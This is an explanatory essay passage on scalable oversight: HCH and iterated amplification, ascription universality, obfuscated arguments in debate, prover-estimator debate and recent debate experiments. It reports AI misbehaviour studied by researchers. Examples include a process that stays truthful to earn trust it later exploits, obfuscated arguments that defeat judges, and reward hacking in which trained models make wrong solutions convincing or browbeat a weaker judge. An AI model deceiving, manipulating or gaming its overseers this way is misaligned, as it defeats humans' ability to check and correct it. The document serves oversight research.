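Self-correction works only while the reasoner is still thinking clearly. An oddly compelling argument might make even a careful person behave unpredictably, and *Paul's research agenda FAQ* points out that a corrigible agent doesn't stay corrigible if it "goes insane". Voting among copies doesn't help, because every copy that reads the argument reacts the same way.

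Christiano's proposed remedy is security amplification, which means combining copies so that fewer inputs can disrupt the whole system than can disrupt a single copy. Roughly, the copies handle a message in pieces so that none of them takes in all of a harmful one, but this also deprives them of context, as described earlier. The system has to be more robust than the human it imitates, because a person rarely meets an argument designed to derail her, while a powerful AI may search for one. Zhu describes robustly preserving alignment during amplification as an open problem.

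A tree can also go wrong without any single harmful message. Suppose forty copies revise an estimate in turn, each seeing only the latest figure and some new consideration. If each raises the figure by one percentage point, an estimate of 50% becomes 90%. Every copy could defend its small change, but a person who compared the first and last figures might see nothing to justify the difference.

Zhu takes this drift seriously. An assistant usually has some freedom in how it reasons, such as which considerations it raises first, and an operator might approve of any of the options. Through a series of such choices, the assistant could unintentionally lead the operator to almost any conclusion. In Zhu's extreme example, the operator becomes a suicide bomber for ISIS through reasoning they approved of throughout.

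Christiano gives two reasons not to abandon the method. A brilliant human assistant could accidentally mislead someone in the same way, which he isn't trying to prevent, and more rational people are harder to mislead. The first reason doesn't help with accuracy, since an accidental false belief is still false. The second depends on how much of a person's rationality a copy can use. A person who finds herself defending a monstrous conclusion can review all the reasoning that led to it, but a copy that lasts an hour sees only one step, so someone has to assign another copy to compare the conclusion with the starting point.

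A persuasive idea can also spread from copy to copy. Suppose each copy that accepts the idea mentions it in questions to ten others. The idea is certain to die out only if, on average, no more than one of those ten accepts it and passes it on. Truth helps an idea spread only if it makes copies more likely to accept it. Hubinger hopes that designers can use their control over the people in the tree to ensure that all the optimising comes from those people and none from "memetic selection", the survival of ideas that are good at spreading.

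Controlling how each copy behaves may not be enough, because even well-meant work can select for misleading arguments. One example is the broad search for ideas that Christiano proposed as a substitute for insight. If one in a thousand flawed arguments would fool the copy that judges them, a search that produces a thousand flawed arguments has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. As the search grows, the system's answers depend more on how well the judging copy resists clever mistakes, and adding searchers does not improve that resistance.

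### Judgment formed in familiar situations

Dai argued that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in people, which he called human safety problems. In his view, researchers therefore shouldn't assume that humans are safe and then try to prove by induction that the systems built from them are safe too. People's judgment formed in a narrow range of situations and may fail badly outside it, and a faithful copy would fail in the same way.

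Dai gave the example of someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. She has to decide whether she may switch it off. The answer might depend on whether she saves it first, whether she ever plans to restart it, or whether identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Few people have trustworthy instincts about such questions. Dai noted that leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because if switching it off is harmless, keeping it running wastes resources that could do more good elsewhere. Asking a million copies of the player would only show what she is inclined to say.

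One of Dai's readers argued that he had the danger backwards, because instinct stops people when reflection leads them astray. If a person's grand theory of society implied that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, the reader said, the gut feeling that this is wrong should win. Dai came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other.

If he is right, one trait on Zhu's list, taking strange ideas seriously, makes people both easier to correct and easier to mislead. A tree may add to the risk of being misled, because copies can easily pass on an argument in writing but struggle to put into a message the feeling that something is wrong with it. The copy above may ignore a reply that reports only that feeling.

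Dai suggested that AI should ultimately answer to idealised humans, such as a simulated person in a safe and familiar environment with good company. The AI would learn from actual people in the meantime. Another researcher doubted that sheltered people could judge situations they had never faced. He gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who defended waterboarding until he underwent it. Christiano replied that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. Copies in HCH have much less choice of experiences, since they don't last long and learn about most things by reading short answers.

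The same researcher hoped to solve human safety problems by training the people who supervise AI not to have them. Supervisors could learn to be more cautious over longer periods and humbler about what they know, and the AI would pick up those habits. Dai asked how this training would deal with one problem he had described. The researcher conceded that good epistemics goes only "some of the way". The player in Dai's example could learn to say that she doesn't know what she owes the creatures. That would keep her from making a confident mistake, and a system that imitated her would be better calibrated, but she would still have to decide about the game.

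Dai also feared that mistakes of this kind would be hard to detect. Engineers eventually learn of their mistakes from experiments, but philosophers have no comparable check. An AI that seemed to help people with philosophy might be pushing them "off the rails", and he didn't see how they would know. The other researcher was more hopeful, partly because AI might develop a mix of abilities much like people's, but admitted having no good arguments for this optimism.

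Christiano distinguished two roles that humans play in iterated amplification. As supervisors, they supply the examples of careful reasoning that the AI learns from. As users, they have goals that the finished AI tries to help them achieve. He compared the supervisor to an engineer at Google and the user to someone visiting its website. Training can reduce supervisors' failures, but he thought that most could not be removed, so the method has to tolerate the rest. Nobody can replace users with highly trained supervisors, so for them he suggested finding out what corrupts people's values, building AIs that are better at helping people work out what they want, and changing institutions to protect them more.

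The inheritance principle is about what a system learns from its trainer. A system could inherit every good habit of an excellent trainer and still leave its users worse informed, for example if they keep asking it for the best case for what they already believe.

### Answering a more important question

Sometimes a virtue causes the failure. Joe Collman's question-ignoring argument, which *Epistemology of HCH* sets out, began as an argument about debate:

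1. A judge who cares about consequences is always really asking which decision would be best for the world.
2. If the stakes are high enough, the judge will act on that question and ignore an instruction to pick the best answer to the one under debate.
3. The stakes are always high when the debaters are extremely capable, because the right information from them at the right time is worth so much.
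4. The most valuable information usually has nothing to do with the question under debate.
5. The judge has the information as soon as a debater presents it, but a win will encourage debaters to offer more like it, so the judge awards the win.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether a contract is enforceable. One answers correctly, and the other describes a cure for a type of cancer. A judge who wants the best for the world has a good reason to choose the cure, but doing so will teach future debaters to ignore the question. Similarly, an altruistic human in HCH might answer a more important question than the one she received.

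In a small HCH tree, a copy seems unlikely to derail the copy above it by answering with important but unrelated information. Training rewards debaters for finding whatever sways the judge, but a copy has only what occurs to it, and few people asked about a contract would know something as important as a cure for cancer. In an ideal HCH, however, every copy can consult an entire tree of its own. A copy asked about one clause of the contract could ask its assistants what information would help the world most, and get an excellent answer. If it passed that answer up, the copy above might receive a description of a cancer treatment instead of the judgement it needed about the clause.

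Here the copies' altruism stops the tree from answering questions, even though altruism isn't an epistemic property. The designers could choose someone who regards answering the question as a duty, or let each copy add an urgent note beside its answer. But a strong sense of duty might make a person slow to speak up when the question itself is a mistake. Notes would keep the answers intact, but each copy higher in the tree would have to decide which notes to pass on, and the same altruism would influence that decision.

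### Extending concepts as people would

Dai's game player has to decide how far concepts such as killing and suffering extend. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that philosophy is largely a tool for such decisions and that advanced AI will face many of them. Philosophers propose a general account of a concept and test it on unusual cases. For example, if knowledge is justified true belief, someone who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock knows what time it is, but most people think he doesn't. Philosophers then adjust the account, or sometimes their judgment of the case, until the two fit.

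Carlsmith suspects that some of these questions, especially in ethics, have no objectively correct answer. Two reasonable extensions of our moral practices might disagree about medical experiments on pigs, and people may still care which an AI uses because one is their own. By "human-like philosophy" he means philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. This is a higher standard than imitation, since the game player might reject her first reaction to the creatures on reflection.

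Carlsmith separates the capability for such philosophy from the disposition to do it. A superintelligence would probably know better than we do how we would extend a concept to a new case. But it might still extend the concept differently in its own decisions, much as a con artist can predict what his victims would call dishonest and do it anyway. Carlsmith therefore expects disposition to be the main difficulty. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* considers the possibility that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default, because whatever makes it so capable also lets it work out the answers. That would be reassuring if the answers are objective, but if they depend on contingent facts about people, competence alone won't make an AI choose our answers.

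HCH offers an attractive answer to the problem of disposition, because a copy of a person is disposed to extend concepts as the person does. The trained model is less certain to share that disposition, because it learns to predict what the person would say, which is a capability rather than a disposition.

Carlsmith worries most about manipulation. People have only a rough understanding of where persuasion becomes manipulation, and an AI that can predict their reactions will meet cases far outside human experience. Often it can't just ask them, either because the situation is too complicated to explain or because there is no time. Worse, the AI may know that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no, so asking is itself a way of influencing the person. A tree of copies has this problem in every message, because a copy that knows exactly how another copy thinks can hardly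 avoid knowing which wording will get which reply, and even an honest copy has to choose one.

Carlsmith doesn't think an AI's philosophy must match ours exactly. An AI with a slightly different idea of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could still be honest in all the cases that matter. Recognising the worst behaviour, such as killing people or lying about one's motives, doesn't require subtle philosophy. He suggests first building AIs that are safe enough for less delicate work, then using them to help with the rest. Researchers can't leave the problem of manipulation until then, because those first AIs will already be able to manipulate them.

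For training, he recommends good examples of people extending a concept while facing a real decision over academic papers. He also proposes letting AIs reflect on their own principles, and perhaps modify themselves in a contained setting, to see what happens. This could test the self-reinforcement argument directly. Researchers could start several models with different amounts of Zhu's epistemic corrigibility and see whether those with more improve while those with less decline. They could measure improvement on questions with known answers, but in ethics they would have to rely on their own judgment, which may have the same blind spots as the models.

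## Whether the combined system can understand a stronger reasoner

Good judgment is of limited use without the relevant facts. Suppose an AI designs a computer that contains a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. A calibrated, self-critical reviewer will still approve the design if they don't notice the backdoor. In iterated amplification, a person working with copies of the previous model reviews the design from a newer model. This team needs all the information the newer model has about the design, and good reasoning habits don't guarantee that the team will have it.

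### Knowing what another system knows

Christiano tried to define the missing property, which he called "ascription universality", in *Towards formalizing universality*. He chose the awkward name partly to show that the definition was preliminary. Roughly, a question-answering system A has the property if A is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation C that it examines.

The definition first needs a way to say what A and C believe. A's beliefs are the answers it gives when asked. C may not be able to answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable method of attributing beliefs to it. For example, someone could watch a chess program's moves, assume it is trying to win, and infer that it expects black to win from a certain position. Or if a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number been composite, one could say that it knows 113,327 is prime.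 Different methods may give C different beliefs, and A has to compete with all of them. Christiano admits that "reasonable" is the vaguest part of the definition. His main condition is that the method mustn't do the hard work itself, for example by factoring the number and crediting the program with the result.

The next step is to compare the two sets of beliefs. It would be too much to ask that A be more accurate than C about everything, because even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. A doctor who learns that a patient is only thirty will think heart disease less likely, and occasionally the patient will have it. Christiano therefore makes the comparison from a third viewpoint, such as yours. Let 𝔼[X] be the value you expect some quantity X to have, and let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be the expectations of A and C. From your viewpoint, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every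 suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

where the vertical bar means "given that". In other words, whatever simple fact you learn about the opinions of A and C, your best estimate of X is your best guess at A's estimate.

For example, let X be 1 if the computer has a working backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. You learn that A gives a backdoor a 2% chance and C gives it 90%. If A dominates C, your estimate should also be 2%, because A has already accounted for whatever led C to 90%. If C's estimate would move you to 40%, you think C has information that A missed, so A doesn't dominate C.

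No single system can dominate every computation, since some other computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore lets the system A depend on the computation C that it must dominate, and writes it as A[C]. The system may get more time when C is more complex and may use C as a hint, for instance by inspecting a neural network's internal activity. The family of systems is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, so that a tree of copies with a budget of kn would dominate any such tree with a budget of n, for some constant k.

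If C proposes a design with a working backdoor, a universal A[C] will know about it. But C could still succeed by luck if it acts on an assumption that A considers silly but that happens to be true. The definition of universality rules out only failures that you would have had reason to expect. Trying thousands of designs until one fooled A would make a failure through luck likely, so Christiano would apply the definition to the entire search, including the selection of the design.

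The definition is demanding because C may contain methods that work for reasons nobody has written down. Suppose C searches many programs, keeps one that predicts past data well, and uses it on new cases. If that program deduces its predictions from rules such as "Bob's eyes twitch when he lies", A can follow the deductions, see how well the rules explain the data, and come to believe the rules. Christiano's harder example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large grid of numbers under certain constraints and reading the forecast from one corner. The rest of the grid may encode true beliefs about the economy, but A would have to work out what each row represents. Christiano hoped this would be little harder than finding the program, because a correct interpretation would explain both the constraints and the accurate forecasts. He called the discussion speculative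 and thought neither debate nor HCH was plausibly universal in practice without an additional mechanism.

### Universal for whom?

A debate that Alice judges may be universal from her viewpoint but not from yours. If you know that the computer's supplier has been convicted of fraud, and Alice doesn't know this, you have a reason to correct her system's estimate. The definition requires the system to know every fact you know, so even a random number you have just thought of is enough to make it fail.

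One reader suggested a weaker condition, that once you have A's estimate of X, nothing else about the beliefs of A or C should change your own estimate. A reply showed that this doesn't help, using an example with two sealed boxes, one of which is yours. A and C both know what is in each box, but only you know which is yours, so A's estimate of what your box is worth is the average of the two. Learning C's estimate for the box you know is yours will then change your estimate, even though C knows nothing that A doesn't.

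This dependence on viewpoint may be tolerable for an ordinary product. Christiano's example is a team of Google engineers who conclude that their AI serves its users well, while users with different beliefs disagree. The dependence is more serious for a low-bandwidth overseer, who can't use much of a person's tacit knowledge. A tree of such overseers can't be universal for anyone who still has that knowledge. One could judge the tree from a less informed viewpoint, but someone must then decide whether that viewpoint is good enough. Christiano thought people should be fairly happy to hear that they would expect good results from an AI if they knew little chemistry. His questioner saw no reason for people to trust a viewpoint less informed than their own. Christiano agreed that the problem came from a deficient definition, and he expected the definition to change.

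### When to defer

Philosophers have studied a closely related question about when to adopt someone else's opinions in place of your own. Under the obvious rule, called Reflection, if you learn that an expert's probability for a claim lies in some range, yours should too. *Evidence*, by Dorst, shows that this rule fails when experts are modest, meaning unsure whether they are the expert. Suppose the expert is either you or Imani. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you think there is a 50% chance that she is. You then learn that the expert, whoever that is, gives Imani a 50% chance of being the expert. Under Reflection, you should stay at 50%. But only you give that figure, so you must be the expert, and you should be certain that Imani isn't.

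Dominance has the same form as Reflection, so a modest A causes the same difficulty. Christiano noticed that his equation becomes tricky when X concerns the behaviour of A or C. Such cases are hard to avoid in oversight, where people often want to know how likely A is to be wrong.

Dorst proposes a weaker rule, Trust. Roughly, if you learn that the expert is at least 70% sure of something, you should be at least 70% sure as well. The Imani case is no longer a problem, because both candidates give her at least a 50% chance, so you learn nothing from hearing that the expert does. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) develop this into an account on which deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of your own. They prove that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than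 yours.

*Local Trust* points out that an adviser can deserve this kind of deference without being perfectly calibrated. Suppose a contract reviewer gives half of all contracts a 75% chance of standing up in court and the other half a 90% chance. In fact, 70% of the first half and all of the second half stand up. Before hearing her opinion of a contract that pays out only if it stands up, you can either decide for yourself whether to buy it or let her decide for you. Letting her decide is at least as good as deciding alone at every price, and better at some. But she fails Christiano's condition, because if you learned that she had said 75%, you would put the chance at 70%.

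Dominance is therefore a stricter condition than a person needs when choosing an adviser. But preferring A's judgment to your own doesn't mean that A has discovered what C knows. A condition weaker than dominance might suit oversight, namely that you would still rather let A decide after seeing C's opinions.

### Ramanujan's insights

Zhu proposed a test case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Somebody once asked the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan to find n and x, given a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the problem for streets of any length, and said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction.

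If HCH is ascription universal, it must dominate an AI that proves theorems the way Ramanujan did. Mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's results, so Zhu accepted that explicit steps are enough to check them. But he doubted that explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions behind them, because he knew of no later mathematician who reasoned that way.

Ramanujan may have been less mysterious than this suggests. The condition on the houses simplifies to

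(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians solve with continued fractions. A later commenter on Zhu's post argues that an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute. The commenter adds that Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believed Ramanujan had worked out every step. But an AI might still use shortcuts that nobody can retrace.

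Christiano answered that a universal reasoner may rely on an intuition because it works. If the prover's guesses have turned out right a thousand times, the tree can conclude that the prover outputs true theorems and trust the next guess without having the prover's insight. The tree has to do more only when the prover's intuitions also imply other facts that nobody can test against that record of guesses.

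The hard case is a process that tells the truth to earn trust that it means to exploit later. A process that always tells the truth and one that does so only when someone can check would both have a perfect record. If you favoured the first hypothesis by 9 to 1 before seeing any theorems, you should still favour it by 9 to 1 after a thousand correct ones. The record is much better at exposing ordinary unreliability, since a process that is right 99% of the time has only about a 0.004% chance of getting a thousand in a row. One critic of Christiano's answer thought the probability of the untrustworthy hypothesis could stay close to 50%, which didn't seem safe. To tell the two hypotheses apart, the tree has to find out what is going on inside the process.

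Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover and then reason the same way. He didn't see why Christiano expected this to take only a constant multiple of the prover's own computation. HCH might first have to make sense of opaque algorithms or develop new theory, and the computation required could grow faster than any polynomial. Even if it grew only with the square of the prover's, understanding a prover that takes a million steps would take a million times as many steps as running it. A commenter suggested rejecting any computation that HCH can't understand within a fixed computing budget. That is safer, but it would give up the prover's insights that are hardest to follow.

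Dai also saw a problem for iterated amplification as a whole. An overseer who understands everything a model is doing while gradually training it is in effect programming it by hand. Dai thought such a slow method would be unlikely to compete with less restricted ways of building AI.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The tree might avoid some of this work if the stronger reasoner had to defend its answers against an opponent, as in the debates that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to iterated amplification. Both rely on people judging small pieces of a larger argument.

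Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics problems, playing all the parts. To find judges who reasoned carefully but couldn't solve the problems themselves, the researchers accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters exploited ambiguous words, for example, the researchers let the other side question a teammate of those debaters who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

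Researchers found no debate rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has a fatal flaw, and both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither can locate the flaw. Suppose they debate RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. The honest debater uses a quick test to show that the number has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without factoring RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range, and nearly every range that a judge examines will contain no factor.

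Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The arguer picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then argues for "A" and for "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. The arguer defends each in the same way, and after ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, of which one is false. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has less than a 5% chance of finding the false one.

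An honest argument can look just like a dishonest one with a hidden flaw. It may also be long and fail if any step fails, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. In the honest physics arguments that researchers mapped out, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. Being careful doesn't help a judge tell the two kinds of argument apart, because any step the judge checks will probably be correct.

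The researchers could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and they give no figure for how often such arguments won. The experiments therefore show that the strategy can be used on ordinary questions, but not how well it works.

The equivalent in amplification is splitting a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive several flaws. Experts rightly believe many things for which there is no such argument that a layperson could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI. An argument that is short when written in steps an AI can check may become impossibly long when broken into steps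 a human can judge.

### Betting on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, answer the problem by giving the second debater a different job. This debater, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each step is. The game works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
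2. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims that would together support the answer.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The players repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains if the estimator's later probabilities or the person's final verdict show an error in the direction the prover named. The gain is proportional to the error, and the stakes rise each round.

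Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimator will be off by only about one point. A prover who can't point to a particular error therefore gains very little.

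Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover who can answer every subquestion, and whose argument is "stable", will on average receive at least a certain reward, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator of comparable computing power that limits the prover's average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover therefore has to be right nearly all the time to receive the full amount.

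An argument is stable with constant ρ if a chance ε of error in each subclaim produces at most a chance ρε of error in the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of published studies support a drug. Overturning the majority would mean discrediting a quarter of those studies, so ρ is 4. In a proof with a thousand steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,000, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in each step could be enough to invalidate the proof.

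The method's computing and accuracy requirements limit how far it can go. The estimator's computing power grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, which is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed earnings are 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. For a question with five levels and a ρ of 4, that is 1/4,096 of the stake in the final round, and the estimator has to be accurate enough for differences that small to matter.

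If a prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the method rejects the claim. The researchers consider this the safer error, but it prevents a stronger reasoner from passing on an insight that depends on a delicate chain of steps. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem, and the guarantees described here are from the revised version.

Both guarantees also assume that the person judges the final claim correctly, but systematic errors would prevent this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption for a person who checks a single model's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out, so using them requires measuring both rates. Problems can also arise in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives when training language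 models to play the prover-estimator game, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Whether debate helps judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer, often the wrong one. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A more capable assistant can therefore make oversight worse if nobody argues against it.

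Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people. They picked ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and wrote a true and a false statement about each of a hundred details. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In the debate group, participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

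The improvement was real, but the judges still did little better than a coin flip. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, while discussing the debate with other judges did not improve it. Among judges who had read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group.

AI judges did less well. With no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues also planted true beliefs in some judges and false ones in others, then had panels of seven discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The result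 for identical judges is discouraging for a tree made of copies of one reasoner.

An earlier study of disputed factual claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had more favorable results for AI judges. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time. Every kind of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

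In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer with no critic. The last column of the table shows the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

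| Stronger model | Judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

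Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the last two pairs, neither condition held. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and described the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Five pairs of models are too few to show which description is better, but under both, a good critic doesn't help a judge who can't or won't check its claims.

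Training adds another danger, because a model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn the judge's weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to find that training debaters to win made judges more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the model submitted solutions directly to the judge, its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising, because the model was learning to make wrong solutions convincing. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%. The researchers put more weight on the critic's stabilizing effect than on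 the small gain in peak accuracy, because nobody can tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

The critic also exploited the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post about the experiment that it wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic" flaws. With no length limit, the critic won almost every debate and the solutions got worse. The researchers solved this by limiting the critic to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle flaw that the judge couldn't have found alone.
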